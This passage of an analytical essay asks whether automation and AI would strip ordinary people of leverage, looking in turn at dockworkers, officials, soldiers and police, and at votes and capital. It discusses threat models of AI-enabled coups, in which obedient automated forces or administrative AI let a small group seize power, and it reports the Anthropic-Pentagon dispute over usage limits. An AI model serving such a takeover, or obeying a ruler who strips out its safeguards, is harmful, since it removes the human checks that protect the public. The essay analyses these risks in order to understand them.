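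Remote operators might also hold the new chokepoints. At some Chinese terminals, they control equipment from more than 30 kilometres away. At a semi-automated terminal in New Jersey, operators work by video and can each handle several cranes. If one person can run four cranes, a terminal with 40 cranes needs ten operators at a time instead of 40. Each operator can then stop more work, but managers need only ten substitutes, who could work from another city. The East Coast contract prevents much of this by banning remote ship cranes and setting minimum staffing for yard cranes.

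Technicians can't stop a port as quickly, because each crane would keep running until it broke down, like the robots in the earlier repair example. Unions have begun to protect maintenance work anyway. S&P Global reported that the 2023 West Coast agreement specified how many mechanics automated terminals must have. In New Jersey, the extra jobs the ILA won are in maintenance.

Data-centre staff and programmers could in theory stop more than any of these groups, because the whole terminal depends on the software that plans unloading and directs vehicles. In Labor Notes' *Labor Power and Strategy Helps Organizers Think Seriously About Chokepoints*, Peter Olney and Rand Wilson ask who writes Amazon's algorithms and repairs its robots, since those workers might be able to halt its deliveries. But software keeps running for some time after its programmers walk out, and a company may be able to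 move it to another data centre if technicians strike. Programmers and technicians may also work for a different firm, far from the dockworkers whose support they would need.

Partial automation therefore tends to give control of chokepoints to fewer people, some of whom may become very powerful. Everyone else benefits only if those people use their power to help others, as the Chilean dockworkers did for students. To remove the chokepoints, machines would also have to do the lashing, guarding and repairs, which is well beyond what most ports have achieved. None of this requires AI that could plan a takeover, and much of the equipment already in use is older than today's AI models.

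Employers could weaken dockworkers' leverage long before every port was fully automated, because they need only enough spare capacity to outlast a strike. Suppose half of a country's imports pass through ports where dockworkers are on strike, and automated ports elsewhere can take two-thirds of that cargo. The strike would then hold up only a sixth of imports. Shipping companies already divert vessels to ports outside a dispute. Dockworkers there can refuse to unload them, as those at Algeciras did, but a fully automated port would have no dockworkers to refuse.

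## The view that administration is decisive

The view that administration is decisive holds that rulers and owners depend above all on the administrators who carry out their decisions. At a port, dockworkers and cranes move the cargo, but customs officers have to clear it and clerks have to send out the bills. A president can order a new tax and a shareholder can demand higher profits, but neither can assess a million tax returns or run a hundred branches alone.

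Administrators also do much of the work of controlling everyone else. A government that wants to break a strike needs lawyers to draft the order and officials to find and pay replacement workers. If AI did this work, a ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people to act against the rest.

### How officials hold up a decision

Suppose a president orders the tax office to investigate the owner of a newspaper critical of the government. An inspector could leave the file untouched for a year, refuse outright, or tell a journalist about the order. The inspector could also investigate honestly and find nothing wrong. That would perhaps be the hardest to punish, because the inspector has done what the president asked.

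The sociologist Max Weber argued in *Bureaucracy* (1968 translation) that officials have so much influence because they know the rules, the files and the details of their field. He thought anyone who gives them orders, whether a king, a president, a parliament or the voters, is a "dilettante" facing an expert. Officials protect this advantage by keeping what they know secret. An absolute monarch was in some ways weaker against them than a constitutional one, because he relied on them for all his information, while a constitutional king could also learn from public criticism.

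Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but according to Weber his officials ignored them. Weber also mentions Prussia's later "canal rebels", officials who opposed a canal that the Kaiser wanted. They could frustrate him because they belonged to a social class whose support he needed.

But Weber denied that being indispensable is enough to give people power, since slaves were indispensable too. Most officials live on their salaries, and a ruler can replace an uncooperative one with someone waiting for promotion. The organisation will work for almost anyone who controls it, so an occupying army needs to change only the top officials. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on as before.

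Even so, officials can check a ruler without a union or a strike, because it takes only one person to leak a document. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of blocking or exposing it. The order gets past all ten only 35% of the time. If AI that always obeys replaces eight of them, the order gets through 81% of the time. The chance might be even higher, since the ruler could keep the two most loyal officials. Developers could build AI that refuses unlawful orders, but a ruler who controlled the system might be able to remove that safeguard.

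### Why AI may take over this work early

Weber's defining features of a modern office include written files and general rules that staff can learn. These features also make office work suitable for AI. Agencies already hold records of past decisions, which developers can use to train and test a system. The system can then read a form, apply a rule and issue a payment without needing a robot. Monge calls governments "information-processing machines" in *Government is a messy job* (2026) and thinks this makes them especially open to change by AI.

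Almost 10% of English health trusts still had no electronic patient records in February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). Monge also points out that government work includes settling conflicts between interests, building trust and answering for decisions. AI could therefore take over many of an official's tasks without taking over the job.

AI could weaken officials before it replaced any of them. Weber describes rulers who set up councils so that experts would keep one another in check. An AI system that had read all of a ministry's files could provide a similar check by giving the minister a second opinion, for example on whether a task needs six months or whether a legal objection is sound. Officials would lose part of the advantage they get from knowing more than the minister, but the minister might come to depend instead on the company that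 supplied the AI.

In administration, the threshold at which ordinary people lose leverage may be closer to the threshold for an AI takeover than it is in logistics. Administrative AI needs access to files, payments and official decisions, while a port machine can do useful work with access to little more than a crane.

### What governments have handed over

In October 2026 the Dutch government announced that it would cut an estimated 25,000 jobs over several years. Central government had a record 160,000 officials at the end of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Dutch government jobs*). Police and defence are exempt, while some departments could lose 45% or even 60% of their staff. Parliament has called for AI to raise the government's productivity by 20%, which would allow about 17% fewer people to do the same work, slightly more than the planned cut of 16%. But the cabinet will not set out its goals for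 AI until early 2027, and it also expects to save money by scrapping rules, having fewer advisory committees and standardising computer systems.

Trials have produced smaller gains than the Dutch parliament wants. In a ten-month French trial, an AI assistant cut officials' writing time by about 12% and the time they spent summarising documents by 16%. Even if those two tasks filled half the working day, the assistant would save at most 8% of officials' time, and less if they had to correct its mistakes. France is now giving the assistant to all public sector workers, but its government has said it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants. An OECD report from September 2025, quoted in the Straits Times, found that government AI projects "often remain in pilot phases".

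The American tax agency, the IRS, lost staff much faster. Its workforce fell from about 102,000 at the start of 2025 to about 74,000 at the end, after a series of dismissals under the Trump administration. Hussein (2026), in *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff*, reports that most taxpayers still received their refunds in 2026 without much delay. The agency's independent watchdog partly credited technology and automation. People who needed to speak to someone did worse. The IRS answered 59% of calls on its main account lines, 34% on lines about compliance and only 19% on the line for victims of identity theft.

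Tax enforcement also suffered. The IRS collected $6.5 billion from audits in the 2025 fiscal year, down from $10 billion a year earlier, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. By January 2026 it had almost 10,000 fewer people working on audits and collections than in fiscal 2024. The drop in revenue equals about $350,000 for each worker who left, but this figure is only a guide, because some of them left after the fiscal year ended and others did not work on audits.

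The agency then hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, which left its headcount mostly unchanged, and its chief called for an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). A Treasury watchdog considers the current headcount consistent with historical levels but found that many experienced employees had left (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*).

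Automation could evidently do much of the routine work at the IRS, but not the difficult cases. The job cuts there are also evidence against the view that officials have great leverage. The government let auditors go even though they probably brought in far more than they cost to employ, and before it had AI that could do all their work. Losing auditors would do little to deter a government that did not mind having fewer audits.

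### People as checkers of AI

Officials may keep a place in administration by checking what AI does. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheap to do, people's capacity to verify it becomes the scarce resource. They expect organisations in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and people check the result and take responsibility for it. The law gives this role some protection. *The Digital Gorilla* notes that the standards for delegating decisions, giving reasons for them and reviewing them in court still assume a human official, even though agencies increasingly rely on AI.

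Catalini and colleagues estimate the cost of checking a task with a simple formula:

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until mistakes become visible ÷ expert's experience

More experienced checkers work faster but earn higher wages. If doubling a checker's experience halves the time per check but quadruples the wage, each check costs twice as much. Checking also costs more when mistakes take longer to appear. A wrong payment may come to light within weeks, while the effects of a bad pension policy may take decades to show. Human checking is therefore most expensive for long-term policy, where a ruler can do some of the greatest harm.

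An organisation will pay for checks only if mistakes would cost it more than the checks do. Suppose AI decides benefit claims and gets 2% of them wrong. Each mistake costs the agency 2,000 if the claimant appeals, and nothing otherwise. A human check costs 15 per claim and catches every mistake, so checking every claim saves the agency money only if claimants appeal more than 37.5% of the mistakes.

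| Share of wrongly treated claimants who appeal | Agency's expected loss per claim without checks | Does a check costing 15 save money? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | No |
| 50% | 20 | Yes |
| 100% | 40 | Yes |

The AI is equally good in all three rows. Whether the agency employs checkers depends on how many claimants can hold it accountable for mistakes, so officials' jobs may depend on the legal rights of the public they serve.

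Catalini and colleagues do not expect the checkers' position to be stable. If AI does the routine work, juniors cannot gain the experience they need to become expert checkers. Each correction an expert makes also becomes training data for the system that may replace that expert. Experts could slow this by refusing to supply the data, but they cannot coordinate to do so in a competitive market. A union might be able to coordinate them. Organisations will also be tempted to let one AI check another, which is cheap but unreliable if both tend to make the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to move to ever fewer top experts over time. They suggest that better tools, simulated training and stricter liability could help people keep up.

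### Does a signature give leverage or only liability?

Suppose the law requires a qualified official to sign every decision that an agency's AI makes. The agency produces 100 with the signatures and nothing without them, and the signers could earn 10 in total elsewhere. If only a few people are qualified and they bargain together, splitting the gain of 90 equally gives them 55. If thousands are qualified and compete for the posts, they get no more than 10, as in Mohseni's result about interchangeable groups. If the government can abolish the requirement and let the AI produce 85 alone, the same equal split gives the organised signers 12.5.

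So a legal requirement gives signers leverage only if they are hard to replace and the people they are supposed to check cannot easily change the law. The second condition is harder to meet in government, because a ruler with a loyal parliament may be able to repeal almost any rule, while a company cannot repeal the rule that an independent accountant must audit its books.

Signers also need enough time to find a reason to refuse. An official who reviews 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a written explanation, most officials will probably approve. They then take the blame for mistakes in decisions they had little influence over.

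Extra pay for taking responsibility isn't necessarily a sign of bargaining power either. If signing pays an extra 5,000 a year but carries a 1% annual chance of a 500,000 claim, the extra pay only covers the expected loss. Large firms can bear such risks more easily than individuals. Catalini and colleagues think a few companies with enough capital to insure AI's work may come to dominate the business of guaranteeing it, and much of the checkers' bargaining power might pass to them.

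### What the public gains and loses

Officials do not always use their influence for the public good. Those who ignored Frederick's decrees helped keep peasants in serfdom. An automated office might have carried out the decrees at once. It could also pay benefits within minutes instead of the weeks an understaffed office takes. But it could stop payments to a ruler's opponents just as quickly, with no clerk to object.

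AI also helps people deal with officials. It can explain the rules, find benefits they are entitled to and write an appeal that once needed a lawyer. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other reputable sources attributed a surge in demand for government services to AI. Some German social courts blamed AI-generated claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. In almost all of the cases, people used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves. The method cannot establish how much of any surge AI caused.

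These surges could give people a new kind of leverage. Thousands of claimants who appeal at once can burden the state, much as strikers do, and they don't need jobs to do it. Their appeals may also push an agency towards employing more human checkers, as in the benefits example.

Schmitz and colleagues think the responses available to governments will probably stop most surges. Fees, limits on the number of requests and requirements to apply in person are the quickest to introduce, but they can exclude people with genuine claims. Hiring staff, redesigning services or using AI to process the claims takes longer. If AI could read and reject appeals at almost no cost, a government would lose little by letting it do so, unless an independent court could overrule the decisions.

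## The view that security work is decisive

On the view that security work is decisive, people's final leverage is that soldiers and police can refuse to act against them. A court ruling against the government has little effect if soldiers and police ignore it, and a president with enough obedient troops can stay in office after losing an election or drive strikers back to work. Machines that did the work of soldiers and police could take that leverage away, even if people still had jobs and votes.

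### Why a ruler needs willing soldiers

Nobody can hold down a country alone, so anyone who wants to rule by force faces a coordination problem. In the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's account in the book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to kill civilians or one another, so in a crisis most want to be on the winning side. Their beliefs about their colleagues can then matter more than their opinion of the government. A government that most soldiers dislike may survive because each expects the others to obey.

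Suppose a soldier who refuses an order faces a punishment of severity 10 if everyone else obeys, and none if everyone else refuses, because nobody is left to punish the refusal. The punishment falls in proportion to the share who refuse. Obeying an order to attack a peaceful crowd causes guilt and shame that are as bad for the soldier as a punishment of severity 4. The soldier will then refuse only if they expect more than 60% of the force to refuse too. If all the soldiers expect the same thing of each other, whether obedience or refusal, they will all do it.

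Soldiers also have friends and relatives outside the army. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after discontent spread through society. He also thinks soldiers in the United States strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to as well, so a president could not count on their help in a coup. These are an interviewee's judgements. Neither shows how often soldiers refuse orders, and many armies have fired on crowds.

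### How automated forces would change this

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce. AI that could do all this work and obeyed one person or a small group would end that dependence. A coup could then happen even in an established democracy, and the new rulers could replace the people who had supported them.

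The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military strategy and public administration, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The report, published in April 2025, described these capabilities as far beyond existing systems. It does not estimate how many leaders would want to seize power.

Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials would lose influence too. Heads of state have had to keep such people on their side because these people could challenge them. So the people most able to prevent automation from going this far also have a selfish reason to do so.

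A ruler might not need to automate the whole force. In the example above, refusal could spread only if more than 60% of the force might refuse. If machines that always obey made up half of the force, the refusers could never reach 60%, even if every human soldier joined them. Each soldier would then do better to obey. The effect depends on how much soldiers hate the order:

| Cost to a soldier of obeying | Share of the force that must refuse before refusing pays | Share of machines at which refusal can no longer spread |
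|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% |
| 8 | 20% | 80% |

These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that machines can punish soldiers as well as people can. Some soldiers would also refuse such orders however severe the punishment. But the model gives a reason to expect that soldiers would stop being a check on mildly unpopular orders first, and on atrocities last.

Cheaper force could also change what governments choose to do with it. In the slides *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke compares what a government gains by taking people's wealth with what it costs to control them by force. Suppose a government could take 30 a year from a mining region, but controlling the region would cost 40. It would have no reason to try. If robots cut the cost to 15, it would gain 15 a year. Gartzke expects automation to make people less valuable both as workers and as soldiers, and expects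 both changes to weaken democracy.

Gartzke makes an exception for knowledge work, which governments cannot easily extract by force. A software designer who does poor work under threat may do excellent work for good pay. If force would yield only 10 from a city of designers, the government in the example would still gain more by leaving them free and taxing them. The exception would protect fewer people as AI became able to do the designers' work.

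### Surveillance can weaken workers who are still needed

Surveillance can reduce leverage without replacing anyone. In the earlier example of ten workers, if the employer, or a government helping it, could identify and remove every organiser, the workers would have to bargain one at a time. Their total pay would fall from 35 to 15, even though the firm would need them just as much as before.

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) distinguishes two ways of preventing collective action: repression, which makes it harder for people to meet and protest, and censorship, which makes it harder for them to communicate, find independent information and coordinate. Many modern autocracies rely more on controlling information than on open repression. A study of Chinese censorship, cited in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), fits this account. It found that the censors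 allowed criticism of the government, which is less of a threat when people can't act on it together, but silenced collective expression.

AI can also carry out surveillance, which used to need many people. If one person can read 1,000 messages a day, a government that wanted to read a billion a day would need a million readers. Some of them would leak what they saw, and others might sympathise with the people whose messages they read. A language model could do the reading without either risk. It could also read soldiers' messages, which would make it harder for soldiers who wanted to refuse orders to find out that their colleagues did too.

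In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They combined records of unrest across China with data on AI companies and government purchases. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020, taken from a global database of events, and nearly 3 million purchasing contracts between 2013 and 2019. After local unrest, governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The purchases also helped the AI industry. MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent while adding to China's capacity for innovation, which can lead to better surveillance.

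This evidence is better than any for automated soldiers because it concerns something governments have already done. But the study measured unrest, which is only a rough guide to bargaining power. People who give up protesting may still be able to quit their jobs or work slowly, which they can do without gathering. The data also predate today's language models, so they don't show what a government could achieve by adding AI that can interpret what people write.

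The cameras in the study made each officer more effective, but did not replace the police. Suppose police can arrest 200 people after a march of 100,000. If they choose at random, each marcher has a 1 in 500 chance of arrest, and most of the organisers remain free. If cameras and phone records let them find the 200 main organisers, the same number of arrests could end the movement.

So people may lose associational power to fairly simple AI, long before machines can do most of their jobs or fight a war. Both autocracies and democracies use these tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites an independent report on a London police trial of live facial recognition and reporting on the technology's spread to regional metro systems in Russia. Countries differ mainly in whether courts, journalists and voters can punish its misuse.

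### What armed forces and police use in late 2026

Armed forces have added AI without replacing most of their people. Fox News reported that the US military confirmed using advanced AI tools in the 2026 conflict with Iran, but said that humans made the final decisions. Police drones mostly give officers a view of a scene from above, and officers still have to make the arrests.

American budgets suggest that this will continue for a while. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft bill from November, would provide about $117 billion for the pay and related costs of active-duty members of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the president requested for priorities that include drones, defences against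 drones, munitions, missile defence and shipbuilding. That total does not show how much would go to machines that could replace soldiers. Another Senate committee wants a new command for robotics and autonomous systems.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 an AI company acted much like a soldier refusing an order. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used a special version of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

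Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company was also concerned that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When it didn't, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

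Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, though the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause important operations to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had similarly argued that the August decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

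According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

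Anthropic had some leverage over the government. The department kept pursuing a contract immediately after blacklisting the company, and by August the government was discussing using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. This suggests the other suppliers were not as good. But Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Few companies would risk that, and Hegseth had already ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use.

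A supplier's refusal is also weaker than a soldier's. A soldier knows what the order is and can refuse on the spot. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contract, and it could neither enforce them technically nor see what the department did with Claude. The decision to refuse belonged to Anthropic's leaders, so it gave ordinary people no leverage. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, did file a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that the few people who build these systems might sometimes refuse, as soldiers have.

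### Would automated forces still need people?

People have to operate, repair and supply the machines, and they could refuse too. Gartzke notes that removing soldiers from the battlefield has so far been impossible because war requires so much thinking.

But a ruler would need far fewer people and could choose them more carefully. Suppose only one soldier in twenty would obey an order to fire on a peaceful crowd. In a force of 10,000, that is 500 soldiers, and the other 9,500 could stop them. If each of the 500 could supervise 20 armed robots, they would control a force of 10,000 robots, and nobody in it would refuse the order.

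Repairers and factory workers, like the port technicians described earlier, cannot stop machines that are already working, and a crackdown may be over in days. Automated security could therefore be enough to defeat an uprising, but a lasting regime would still need these workers unless machines replaced them too. They might be too frightened to strike, but they could still do their jobs badly in ways hard to detect.

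### Would rival forces protect people?

Different services, companies and countries will probably control different machines, and they may check one another. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Anyone who tried to seize power would then still face a version of the coordination problem, because they would need the support of several independent groups.

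But it is easier to get agreement from a few commanders than from thousands of soldiers. Rivalry can also lead a country that fears falling behind to deploy automated weapons before it has adequate safeguards. And rivals protect ordinary people only if at least one of them needs the public or answers to it. Gartzke's slides give the example of a war between two automated armies. The side that loses the robot battle can refuse to give in, so the winner may try to force a surrender by killing civilians. Both sides would then treat people as targets even though neither needed them as soldiers.

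### Can the law bind the machines?

Governments could require AI to obey the law, or require people to stay in control of it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules for autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft would require that human operators can supervise the weapons, stop them and take manual control, and that the systems record how they chose targets. The rules would also ban any use of AI in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

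The rules were still part of a draft in the autumn. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions* (2026), the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill by mid-October, and a Senate committee had approved the Senate's version. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

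Even if they pass, these rules are better suited to preventing accidents than abuse. Manual control helps if a robot picks the wrong target, but not if the person at the controls has ordered an attack on protesters. The Arms Control Association adds that the draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than several competing proposals, and that the administration wants to cut by two-thirds the budget of the office that would test the weapons.

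AI that refused unlawful orders would help more. It might be a better safeguard than human soldiers, because nobody could threaten its family and every copy would refuse at once. In the model above, such machines would increase the share of the force that refuses, so each human soldier would have less to fear from refusing too. But Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow a president to have military robots programmed to follow only the commander-in-chief. The appeals court also worried about AI that shuts down during an operation, which gives armed forces a respectable reason to prefer machines that never refuse.

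As with AI in administration, much depends on who controls the system. A ruler would have to persuade or frighten thousands of soldiers separately, because each has a conscience, whereas a single software update could alter an entire robot army. Davidson and colleagues therefore put more trust in safeguards that no leader can remove alone, such as independent oversight and terms of service that the technology itself enforces. Anthropic's contract had no technical enforcement of that kind.

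## The view that votes, property and organisation matter more than any capability

On this view, people's bargaining power depends on their votes, property and organisations, and it can survive whatever AI learns to do. The earlier views tie leverage to work that AI might take over, so they have difficulty accounting for pensioners. Pensioners do little paid work, and few employers would suffer if they all stopped, yet governments pay them large sums and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions. Shareholders receive dividends without working for the company, and a court will protect the house of someone who has never had a job.

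### Who argues this about AI

Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose work is not highly valued, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, give this as a reason to doubt that people would inevitably lose support once AI did their work. They describe how such payments could last even if the funders need nothing from the recipients. Suppose each of 100 machine owners owes 10 in tax. An owner who refuses saves 10 but loses 30 to enforcement by inspectors and courts, which the other owners' taxes fund. Each owner therefore pays, although all would be richer if they stopped together.

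That last clause is the weak point. Trammell and Ho note that the same logic could support a purely charitable arrangement, in which machine owners give money to non-owners because other owners insist on it. A shock or a new agreement among the rich could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans could keep their economic influence through property. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, people could tax away more than half of them. Either way, humans would still have most of the money, so companies and producers of culture would still have to please them. But the post also says that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to keep this influence, and that economic power will probably become much more concentrated.

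### Did anyone win these rights without being needed?

The usual reply is that people who were needed won these rights and still protect them. In Trammell and Ho's summary of the historical version, democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because factories needed literate workers living close together, and such workers could strike if they had no vote. If those conditions disappeared, democracy might eventually disappear too.

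Pensioners fit this reply quite well, since most of them used to work and many have children who work now. Today's workers also expect to grow old, so a government that cut pensions would anger people whose labour and taxes it needs. Their example shows that a person can do well without being needed, but not that a whole population could.

One could separate the two claims by comparing people who do equally little paid work but have different political rights, such as pensioners, who can vote, and children, who cannot. If governments protect pensions better than spending on children when money is short, votes probably matter independently of labour. But both groups have working relatives, whose labour may also help protect them. A harder test would be a country whose government has long had little need for most people's work or taxes, as in some oil states.

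A few years of generous payments after AI had replaced most workers would not show whether votes and laws are enough to maintain support for people who are no longer needed. If they are enough, support should continue for as long as elections and courts do. But even if support ultimately depends on being needed, it might take a generation to erode, because laws and habits change slowly.

### Would owning capital be enough?

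Europe's landed aristocracy once owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but it lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years of industrialisation, in many countries peacefully. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses this example to argue that owners can lose power without having their property confiscated. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to people who had started with little and reinvested their profits. Landowners could in theory have bought a share of everything, but it is hard to invest in new firms early, and even today nobody can buy a share of every start-up.

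A small loss of share in each round of growth adds up. Suppose the economy doubles repeatedly, and each time the original owners get 90% of the returns on their wealth while newcomers get the other 10%. The original owners' share of all wealth falls by 5% with each doubling. After 14 doublings it is below half, though they are about 8,000 times richer than when they started. According to the post, something similar will probably happen to humanity, and people may live much better while their share of the economy, and their control over it, shrinks.

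In the post, the newcomers are AI systems that build up capital of their own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that competition would lead to this, because an owner can let AI make money unsupervised and still keep the proceeds. If AI cannot own property, the newcomers will be human founders and managers. That would greatly reassure people who worry about humanity as a whole, but it would make little difference to people who own nothing in either case.

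Ownership also gives less control than it seems to. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and someone with a few shares in each of 500 companies has little reason to study any of them. The post predicts that this gap will widen when AI runs the companies. It also predicts that people's political power will last longer than their economic power, and that welfare states will pass on part of the new wealth. It therefore supports this view's claim about votes more than its claim about property.

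Most people already have little capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

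### Spreading ownership and fixing redistribution in law

Growiec and colleagues, like Restrepo, expect almost all income to go to the owners of machines once AI can do all the essential thinking. They conclude that only policies that target who owns the machines, or the income from them, would then reduce inequality. They assume that the AI does what people want.

Governments could spread that income in several ways, and Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital.

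| Arrangement | What people would hold | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Charity from machine owners | Nothing | Owners stop giving |
| Universal basic income | A regular payment, and votes for the politicians who set it | A government cuts the payment |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Votes for a government that is itself a shareholder | A government spends the fund or uses it for its own ends |
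| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, perhaps with voting rights | They sell the shares, or a government takes them |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Their own machines, and a device to stop them | Someone seizes or disables the devices |

The size of a payment matters as well as its form. A basic income of 10,000 is 20% of average income when the average is 50,000. If average income grows tenfold and the payment stays the same, it falls to 2% of the average. Growiec and colleagues favour either universal basic capital or a basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by taxing that income.

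Shares have an advantage over tax-funded payments if companies can move abroad. A government can lose the tax when a company leaves, but shareholders receive their dividends wherever it goes. This helps only people whose country or pension fund owns part of the company. In Growiec and colleagues' model, foreign ownership of AI has the same effect on inequality within a country as AI that keeps its earnings for itself. Voters in a country with no large AI companies may therefore have little to redistribute, even if their democracy is strong.

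If the state gave everyone shares, too many people might sell them, because a seller gets the whole price while the harm from more concentrated ownership falls on everybody. Trammell and Ho mention this as one reason to restrict sales, or to have the state hold capital for its citizens instead of giving them cash. But a state fund brings back the danger that *Gradual Disempowerment* described, in which citizens depend on a government that does not depend on them.

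The kill switch, which Trammell and Ho admit may sound cartoonish, is the proposal closest to a strike, because its holders could stop machines much as workers now withhold their labour. They would also face the same problems as strikers. If 100 million people each controlled a hundred-millionth of the machines, one person could stop almost nothing, and those who joined a shutdown would lose income while it lasted. People's leverage would come from capital instead of labour, but they would still have to organise to use it.

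Law can make these arrangements harder to undo. A constitution might require two-thirds of parliament to agree before anyone could cut the payments, which would protect people from a narrow majority but not from a ruler whose automated police ignored the courts. People would also have to win such protection while they still had leverage. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* argues that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them, but warns that AI is eliminating jobs before the people in them come to see themselves as a group that could demand ownership.

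### Collective bargaining over data

People also supply AI companies with writing, pictures, research and records of how they use AI products. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that the people who supply this material bargain over it through organisations they trust. A coalition of journalists or scientists could demand payment, limits on how a company uses their work, or reports on that use.

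Journalists need a coalition because competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of supplying one more unit, and another copy of an article costs almost nothing to supply. A journalist who bargains alone therefore gets very little, like the interchangeable suppliers in Mohseni's model.

Suppose an archive pooled by many newspapers would add 100 to an AI company's profits, and the newspapers could earn nothing from it elsewhere. If the company has no other way to get the material, an equal split gives the newspapers 50. If it can gain 80 without a deal by copying from the open web, the deal adds only 20, and the newspapers get 10. Vincent and colleagues report that AI companies already train on scraped and sometimes pirated material, and that some try to train on the output of rivals' models. A company might then benefit from the archive without dealing with its owners. The paper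 therefore urges producers to close off such backdoor access.

Competition law is another obstacle, because sellers who agree on terms together can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state clearly which joint ventures are legal. They prefer bargaining to regulation alone, since AI companies have political influence and rules are slow to change. They also doubt that freely available models would spread power widely enough, because using them profitably still takes capital.

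Data bargaining supports this view less than ownership does. It works only while AI companies need something from people, and a data strike withholds only new material, so companies keep what they have already collected. Journalists and scientists may keep some leverage for years because the world keeps changing and someone has to report on it. If AI could gather the news and run the experiments itself, they would lose that leverage as any other worker would.

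### How politicians discuss AI and work

Voters can also restrict AI directly. A data centre needs land, electricity and official permission, so elected politicians can block one even if its owner employs hardly anyone. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in 2026 to halt construction of new AI data centres nationwide. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) mentions the bill at the start and shows how unusual the bill's approach is.

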